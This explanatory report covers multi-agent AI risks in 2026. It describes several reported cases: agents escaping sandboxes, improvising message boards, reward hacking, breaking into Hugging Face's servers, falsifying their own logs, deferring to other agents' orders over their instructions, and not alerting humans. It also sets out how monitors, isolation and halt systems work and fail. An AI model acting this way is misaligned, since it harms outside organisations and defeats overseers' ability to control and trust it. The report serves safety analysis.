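Agents can also change one another's behaviour. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent would continue unsafe work that another model had begun. In each of 20 scenarios, an agent received an ordinary task, a direct request to do something harmful, or a record of unfinished work that ended just before the harmful action. The only new instruction given with the record was "Continue". The table shows how often the agents carried out the harmful action.

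| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Each percentage comes from only 20 runs, so even 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The record also appeared as the agent's own recent history, which may be more persuasive than a colleague's message. When Wu and colleagues cut the record short, DeepSeek V4 Flash did no harm, but mostly because it stalled rather than because it corrected the plan.

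Wu and colleagues compare the spread of such behaviour to an epidemic. In the simplest case, an affected agent passes its work to d others before somebody corrects or isolates it, and each of them adopts the behaviour with probability q. The average number of new cases per affected agent is:

R = d × q

If q is 0.4 and d is 2, R is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches five agents on average (1/(1 − 0.8)) before it dies out. If d is 3, R is 1.2 and the outbreak can keep growing. A first case can be very unlikely in any single decision but likely across a whole group. If an agent goes wrong once in 10,000 decisions, a group that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one such case. Wu and colleagues didn't measure d or observe an outbreak, so the model shows only what could happen.

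In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied how ideas spread through groups of agents. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They had a language model write messages carrying such ideas, kept the messages that spread best and had the model vary those. They gave one agent in a team of six coding agents a belief in AI supremacy and allowed it only to send messages. The belief spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5.

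In a second test, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so only what they had saved in files carried over. Some messages told agents to perform an action, such as running an unknown program, and to copy the message exactly. These messages spread at a nearly constant rate from one meeting to the next. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible to them as the weaker Haiku 4.5, so capability alone gave little protection. Agents that stored the message in their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, compared with 17% for agents that stored it in another file.

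Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped almost all of the spread, even when the researchers evolved new messages to overcome the warning. Some warned agents also persuaded affected partners to delete the message. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", and Anderson interprets their results as showing that it is easy to mitigate for now.

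Other defences have worked less well. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studied misaligned agents that left notes for later agents in a shared memory, and found that every leading model tested could pass on its goals in this way. A Claude Opus model that audited the agents reduced the spread from 71% to 34%. With the shared memory removed, the spread was still 11%, because the agents used ordinary files instead. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents became more antisocial in three-player games, and that repeating their instructions often made this worse.

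Timing may explain part of the difference. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that preventing a belief from becoming established in a group is easier than removing it later. A warning before the first contact would therefore do more good than an audit afterwards.

### Reasons for doubt

Researchers staged nearly all of these failures. Anthropic gave its agents contradictory instructions, Papadopoulos and colleagues selected messages for their ability to spread, and Wu and colleagues used a model with weakened safeguards to write the unsafe work. Such experiments can show that a failure is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary use. A company would seldom order three incompatible versions of one program, and its access controls might prevent much of the sabotage.

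Anthropic also tested only its own models. A more varied group would avoid some problems, such as every agent flooding a queue in the same way, but would make others worse, as the driving experiment shows.

The truces reached by Mythos 5 suggest that developers can train models to handle conflict better, but teaching them to stand up to one another can apparently make them worse partners. Anderson reports that earlier Claude models lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in a simulated contest between vending businesses. Anthropic traced this to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out for Claude Opus 4.8. Training agents to cooperate may instead make them too ready to follow a group.

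A group can also be safer than its members. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in 5% of tasks, and a second agent without the same blind spots catches 80% of those mistakes, harmful mistakes remain in only 1% of tasks. Huang and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that groups withstand faulty members better when agents challenge one another's work or an inspector reviews their messages. Most of these experiments had the checking designed in, so they don't show whether agents would restrain one another unprompted, which agents had the chance to do in the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

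## The Hugging Face incident: agents that communicated without permission

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents separate tasks and meant to keep them apart and off the internet. Without any person telling them to, the agents found a way to leave one another messages, shared what they learned, and attacked Hugging Face, which was not part of the test.

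Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI.

### The first notes

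OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, many without internet access. The agents could still reach Artifactory, a service on OpenAI's network that they used to install software, and many shared one login for it.

On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI had accidentally made the task impossible. While the agent kept trying, it happened to leave a file in Artifactory. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May other agents found such notes and began adding their own.

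The shared login let the agents write files, so they didn't have to break into anything to do this. But by 26 May, some had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the message board. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights over Artifactory, and a security alert the next day led staff to the messages. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

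The agents' heavy use made Artifactory crash on 4 July. Security staff blocked the route to administrator rights. On 6 July they switched to a new installation, which erased the board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the people leading the response didn't realise how significant the messages were. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

### Impossible tasks and an imaginary check

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw can't be used this way. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of tasks are impossible for this reason. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

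OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, some with budgets large enough to run for days. On 8 July, one of them concluded that the flaw it was working on could never reveal the flag, because the program discarded the output that the flaw affected. The agent had noticed other agents using Artifactory and left a request for help where they would see it. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

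Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved, and most of the board's members were working on these unsolved tasks. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Part of this gap may be due to time, since an agent that can't finish keeps running and has longer to find the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym had no second check on whether they had used the intended flaw, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to expect such a check, and much of what they did over the next few days was an attempt to fool it.

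### How 1,200 agents organised themselves

By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the board's founder introduced itself. It had a much larger budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and let it take over the research. The new agent wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate, "not own everything", and began handing out work.

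Nobody had appointed this coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of the board's total while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. With only a tenth of the assignments, it wasn't in full command, although Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* calls the arrangement a "sprawling hierarchy". Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face.

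The agents divided up the work. Some studied how the test was scored, some searched for passwords, and others built shared tools. They claimed resources, asked one another to hold off, and let others veto their plans. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and by 13 July at least 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. As with A2A's agent cards, a signature could show which agent had sent an order but not whether that agent had the authority to give it.

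These arrangements often failed. One agent gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, received no answer and went ahead. Another complained that others were ignoring its requests to pause.

Some experiments could ruin the run of any agent that tried them. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find volunteers, usually agents that had nearly used up their budgets. Recruiters also pressured agents that had already seen a flag obtained by cheating and so expected to fail. One such agent still had a very large budget but reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent announced a risky test to the board, and its transcript ends right afterwards.

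Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached some goals that no single agent could have, because an agent working alone can't learn from an experiment that ends its own run. They also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. In the period they studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scorer.

### The break-in and its discovery

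On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, and by the afternoon another was running its own commands there. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access to several groups of servers. They ran code in 41 of the company's data-processing programs and downloaded four private code repositories.

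About 700 agents took part, roughly 95% of them running on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined. Wijk and colleagues used a model to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, with many seeking both. The break-in therefore resulted mostly from the effort to fool the imaginary check.

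At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the leaders of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July.

Meanwhile, agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. Their activity set off an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI's staff found stolen credentials that matched ones Hugging Face had already replaced, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed its role. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI apparently didn't know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

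### Agents that objected

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but few stopped for that reason. One agent summed up its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and did not take part. Another proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a private dataset, and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after a different agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). The agent that vetoed it had the same handle as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. The agents could evidently stop one another from using a particular tactic while continuing the wider attack.

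No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone but didn't look for one. Some took their concerns to the board instead, treating it as a legitimate authority.

### Four proposed causes

OpenAI blames the incident on a combination of reward hacking, persistence, unauthorised communication and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. It examined the models' past training for each of these behaviours.

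The evidence for reward hacking is strong. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, but the site had no such setting. The agent gave itself extra rights on the computer, changed the time and was rewarded. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, but it can't say how much of the later behaviour this explains.

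OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. Agents were more likely to join the board if they had harder tasks or did more reasoning. Some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's customers can use. This fits the idea that persistent agents misbehave when a task has no solution and they have no acceptable way to give up, but agents that run for longer also have more chances to come across the board.

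OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages came from multi-agent training, in which it rewards models for working together through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without that tool improvised their own channels. The summary says that severe cases, such as sharing data, became more common during a training run, though the technical report adds that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same. This evidence comes from reviewing old transcripts rather than from training a comparable model without the tool. It also allows a more direct explanation, because the research model was in training while the first board existed and may have learned during that time that such boards were useful.

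The best evidence that agents adopted one another's goals comes from one exchange. An agent about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems stopped because its instructions didn't cover those systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. This is the same mistake that prompt injection exploits, except that the message came from another agent. However, deference was a less common motive than interest in the scorer. Of the 100 agents whose motives Wijk and colleagues classified, 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help the others.

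### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI's account runs from the spring to late July and covers training, security and the attack on its own network. The outside investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, a period set by OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues focused on the last week. By agreement with OpenAI, they didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so their own report doesn't confirm it.

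The investigators had most of the relevant records, including just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. But many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and summarise them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

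The two reports also seem to conflict on tampering. Some agents tried to falsify the records of their own actions, mainly to fool the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The reports may be describing different logs. The alterations Wijk's team found were all small, obvious tests, but the team couldn't rule out subtler ones.

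### Would deployed agents do the same?

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, long runs and messages from other agents happened to coincide. The test conditions also differed from those in which customers use its models. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work so that it could measure the agents' full hacking ability. The agents had simpler instructions than its products use, and the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on these tests.

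After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack computer systems outside their ExploitGym task. When the models run with the harness and instructions from OpenAI's products, the rate "can drop over 100x", according to the summary. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and "can" suggests that the drop is sometimes smaller. Even a hundredfold drop could leave some attackers in a very large group. If it applied equally to the 700 attackers, seven would remain. A group that small might never have formed, but a single agent was enough to start the board.

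OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and did not seem to be hiding their reasoning. But OpenAI had improved the monitors used in its review using what it knew about the incident, so they may do worse on a new kind of misbehaviour. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and in June they followed one to the message board but let the test continue.

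The incident is therefore weak evidence about how often an ordinary customer's agent would attack another company. It is stronger evidence about what agents may do in an AI company's internal tests, where the newest models often run with fewer safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one experimental model.

### Other message boards

Reports of a third board make the incident look less like an outlier. In early September, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale and a co-author revealed that agents had been posting on DseWiki, a volunteer-edited German programming wiki. The agents shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names over six weeks. The agents chose the names themselves, so the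 number of names may not match the number of agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* cites a Reuters count of more than 15,000 edits.

The agents had described themselves as OpenAI's, which proves little on its own, but OpenAI has since acknowledged the incident. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called it a case of misalignment similar to ones it had already disclosed, but did not say when it had learned of the incident. Unnamed sources told Reuters that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May*, OpenAI denies that its lawyers discouraged one and says the wiki incident was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach.

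The two cases may well have no direct connection, but the behaviour is the same and the timing is close. Reuters, which Willison quotes, dates the takeover of the wiki to the spring, which is also when the first notes appeared in Artifactory. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to create improvised boards since at least May.

Agents from another company have done something similar. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and safeguards against hacking off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute, which says no harm resulted, also found that instances of the model had coordinated across test runs. When it later replayed the scenario, the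 model attacked no less often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Newer Claude models attacked less often. Like OpenAI's test, this one used reduced safeguards, so it is also better evidence of how models behave in testing than in ordinary use. But it weakens the case that one company's training caused the behaviour.

### How close to a loss of control?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, says in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get."

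Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, said the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover compared with the typical reward hack known six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test or read an answer file. In the scenario Cotra fears, agents first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company and disable the systems that could detect it. They then draw in newer, more capable models as the company hands over more of its work to AI, and gradually gain control of the company. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same AI systems. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step by about the end of February 2027, but did not predict a takeover by then.

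Critics ask how agents would get from controlling a company's computers to controlling people. Some also doubt that these agents were "rogue" in any deep sense. They argue that the agents were trying too hard to pass a test, and sent messages and falsified records because doing so helped them pass. Others blame OpenAI for inadequate precautions, since agents on machines with no network connection could not have reached Hugging Face.

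The last objection is right about this incident but doesn't explain why so many agents joined in. The evidence about the agents' aims supports the critics more. Wijk and colleagues found frequent attempts to get past automated checks but only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people. Cotra's "halfway" also expresses alarm rather than a testable estimate, since there is no scale for measuring the distance to a takeover.

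Cotra makes a stronger case about what the agents could do with other aims. They passed work on to successors, gained access that might be useful later and altered some of the records that investigators would read. They did all this to fool an automated scorer, and Cotra worries that a future group could use the same abilities to fool the people in charge.

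## Safeguards and rules for deployed agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an AI company's internal tests, and some ran for days. Agents that work for customers usually stop much sooner. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. These figures predate Claude Fable 5.2, which can run for days, so the longest runs are probably much longer now.

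### How people supervise agents

By default, Claude Code asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions used it more than 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to people no longer checking every step and instead watching for trouble.

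That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of safety, because a user who often corrects an agent's code may still miss a command that deletes a database. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

The study also covered about a million tool calls by agents that Anthropic's customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic often couldn't tell whether an action was real or part of a test. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot.

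Developers disclose little about how they test agents. The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index examined 30 widely used agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. Some of these developers may test thoroughly without publishing the results, but customers can't tell which ones do.

### Permissions and approval

Narrow permissions limit the damage from a mistake or a prompt injection, but someone has to work out in advance what each job needs. They also cover only the access the owner grants. In one of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September, agents found developer keys online and used them to get Census Bureau data, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Nobody had given the agents those keys, so a careful list of permissions would have helped only if the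 harness had also blocked credentials from elsewhere.

Approval lets a person stop a harmful action before it happens, if they have time to understand it. If a coding agent takes four actions a minute, someone who approves them all has 15 seconds for each and no time for other work. With five such agents, the reviewer would have three seconds per action. Anthropic reported in a later study that Claude Code users use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week, which would mean 4,800 requests a week from a single agent at this pace.

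A human reviewer can keep up with a small group of agents by reviewing only irreversible actions. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, five agents produce about 10 requests an hour, which leaves six minutes for each. But a thousand agents produce 1,920 an hour, or one every 1.9 seconds. The harness also has to recognise which actions are irreversible. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the five agents' other actions, the reviewer would get 24 unnecessary requests an hour in addition to the 10 necessary ones, and might start approving requests without reading them.

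A model can do part of the reviewing. OpenAI's Auto-Review checks Codex's risky actions and can refuse them. OpenAI reported that, on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, Auto-Review cut the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol from 22.0% to 4.3%, but that of GPT-6 Astra only from 2.4% to 1.8%. It missed about three quarters of Astra's mistakes, perhaps because the mistakes a careful model still makes are also hard for another model to detect.

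### Isolation and reversible actions

Isolation protects outside systems even when an agent ignores its instructions. It suits training and testing, where an agent can often work with copies of files and web pages. An agent that answers customers' emails needs a connection to the outside world, so its owner can only restrict which services it contacts. Isolation is also expensive to do well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that stricter isolation after the Hugging Face incident caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

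When an agent must act on real systems, its developer can make many of its actions reversible. Deleted files can go to a folder that keeps them for 30 days, and outgoing emails can wait half an hour before they leave. These safeguards require extra storage and add delay. The waiting period must be longer than the time people need to notice a problem and respond. If a monitor takes 15 minutes to raise an alert and a person takes three more to respond, an email held for only ten minutes will leave before anyone can stop it.

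Disclosing information is the hardest kind of action to reverse. TechSpot reports that an internal OpenAI model published a researcher's access token for the code-hosting site GitHub while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task. The owner of a token can cancel it, but there is no way to make a medical record private again after strangers have read it.

### Logs and monitoring

An activity log lets people reconstruct what an agent did, undo some of it and work out who was responsible, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. A complete log also contains whatever private information the agent handled, so it needs protection too. Logs fail if they are too long for anyone to read or if agents can edit them, as some did in July. Storing logs where agents have no write permission prevents such edits.

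Monitoring means checking the agent's behaviour while it works. In the system OpenAI described in August, small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models.

False alarms are another drawback of monitoring. Suppose one session in 10,000 involves serious misbehaviour, and a monitor catches 95% of those sessions while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. A million sessions would produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 12 would be correct. Raising the alert threshold to reduce false alarms would cause the monitor to miss more misbehaviour.

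OpenAI tested a monitor for long-running agents by replaying a small number of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but a monitor built in response to known failures should do well on them. IT Brief New Zealand reports that when the monitor pauses a session, the user reviews the case and can let the model continue. The final decision therefore still depends on how carefully the user reviews the case.

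Monitoring also works less well if the agent's reasoning is uninformative. In tests where models were explicitly asked to evade monitoring, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems with fewer written steps, but says Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require.

### Halt orders and the September pause

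A halt order is the last resort when other safeguards fail. OpenAI's rules already provided for one in August. If its monitoring system detected a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that the alert was false. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity.

In early September, OpenAI announced a much better result from its models on a test it had built based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%.

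On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. It was supposed to answer a research question using a stored copy of the web. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. That is five times as long as the August rule allowed.

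The episode doesn't contradict Astra's result, because the agent ran on an internal research model and was doing a search task rather than a hacking task. But it does show that one test can establish little about a company's models in general. Even for Astra, a score of 0% doesn't rule out rare failures. For example, a model that stays within bounds in 300 out of 300 test runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar tasks.

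OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that its safety case assumed the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so. The first assumption was false. Although the second was true, the safety case evidently also depended on someone or something stopping the run after detection. OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October.

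### OpenAI's rules since November

In a safety case, a developer sets out evidence and arguments that a system is safe enough to run, as engineers do in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says structured safety documents should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability can bring unpredicted behaviour.

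OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current approach on 18 November. A model has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for ordinary work and another before release. The table follows the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no live internet | Isolation and monitoring |
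| Staff use | The internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code | Training for good behaviour, automatic filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect it to | Training for good behaviour, automatic filters, investigation of misuse |

For research, OpenAI now uses three layers of isolation and has its strongest models continually try to break through them. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job. The step from research to staff use is probably the riskiest, because the model gains access to OpenAI's own systems before the wider testing that comes with a public release.

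A new system for halting research jobs addresses September's most obvious failure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and also if the system itself breaks down. It acts on the servers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each experiment. If the person who acknowledged the September alert had used such a system immediately, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the first misbehaviour instead of after almost three hours.

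Most of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem, and a faster halt doesn't shorten that time. Stopping a model also doesn't stop programs it has already started on other computers, such as the scripts that Anthropic's agents used to flood a job queue. A sudden halt can also cause damage, for example by leaving a company's customer records half moved from one database to another.

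OpenAI designed these rules, and its staff decide whether a model has met them, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also decides which incidents to disclose. Any employee can propose publishing one, and if people disagree, an internal safety group decides. Outsiders test the most capable models before release, but the incidents of July and September happened during research.

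### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw individual patients' records. The Australian authorities learned of the breach only in September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

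Late notice matters even if an agent takes nothing valuable. A website's owner can't repair a weakness without knowing about it, and somebody with worse intentions may find it in the meantime. After three months, the server logs may no longer exist, and the owner would then have to rely on the AI company's account of what happened.

It is also unclear who should have reported the intrusion. The government ran the website but may have had no way to distinguish the agent from other visitors. OpenAI had the agent's records, but Australia's data-breach law mainly requires the organisation that held the personal information to report a breach, and only when serious harm is likely. The law was written for organisations that lose data, and it fits poorly when a company discovers that its own software intruded on another organisation's system.

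### One owner or many

OpenAI could at least stop its own agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the available controls depend on who governs the interacting agents. The Australian government commissioned the report, which appeared in August, but it isn't government policy. It describes three situations: one organisation governs every agent, several organisations operate agents under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. The table applies this division to four safeguards.

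| Safeguard | One owner | Several owners with agreed rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt order | Can stop every agent | Each owner stops its own; the operator can exclude agents | Each owner stops its own |
| Activity log | Can cover the whole group | Covers what the members agree to share | Each side has its own part |
| Testing | Can test the whole group before use | Possible if the members cooperate | Nobody knows in advance which agents will meet |
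| Permissions | One person or team can set them all | Shared rules can set a minimum | Each website controls only its own access |

Only someone who owns all the agents in a group can be sure of being able to stop every agent, read a complete log, test the actual group in advance and change all the instructions at once. That owner won't necessarily use these controls well, since OpenAI owned all the agents on its message boards in July.

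When the agents have several owners, contracts have to replace some of this control. For example, a marketplace could require sellers' agents to keep logs and expel those that cheat. On the open internet, the traveller's agent can't inspect or stop the airline's agent, so its owner depends on signatures, public standards and the law. Reid and colleagues conclude that controls become harder for a company to apply at each step. A company can still limit what its own agent may accept from unknown agents, or keep it off the open internet.

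### Standards and laws

Most guidance written specifically for agents is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, asked for public comment on the security of agents, and shortly afterwards it announced its agent standards initiative. A NIST centre also proposed a project on how organisations should identify agents and authorise their actions. Voluntary standards can still become influential, because companies often write them into contracts and courts may consult them when judging whether somebody took reasonable care.

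Singapore's governance framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before deployment, make specific people responsible for the agent, and decide which actions need human approval. It also recommends testing and monitoring agents and telling users what an agent can do. The framework warns that people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. The calculation above doesn't account for this weakness in human approval.

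The European Union's AI Act is binding but has no separate category for agents. Its strictest rules for AI systems depend on what a system is used for. An agent that ranks job applicants is likely to count as high-risk, which would require automatic logs and a person who can oversee and stop it. An agent that repairs websites generally wouldn't count as high-risk. Classifying systems by use makes sense for harm that comes from the intended use, but a website agent with broad permissions can also do serious damage outside that use. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone most of them, until December 2027 at the latest.

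Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Their developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but lawyers could disagree about how far this exemption covers a developer's internal tests. This matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

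### Who is liable for an agent's act

No major legal system treats an AI agent as a person that can owe money, so the law has to hold someone else responsible for what it does. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal considered a case in which an Air Canada chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars.

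Legal responsibility is often easier to determine when an agent makes a contract. Laws in almost every US state allow software to make a binding agreement even if no person reviewed it. If a traveller lets an agent buy tickets and it buys the wrong ones, the traveller will probably have to pay the airline. The traveller may then try to recover the money from the agent's developer, though the developer's terms of service will often limit that claim.

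Liability for harm to strangers is harder to assign because several parties may have contributed. A developer trained the model, another company gave it tools, and a user set the goal. A court applying ordinary negligence law would ask what each could have foreseen and prevented. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, though the injured person still has to prove the rest of the case.

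EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. People harmed by a defective product can then claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive protects individuals and doesn't cover a company's purely commercial losses, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

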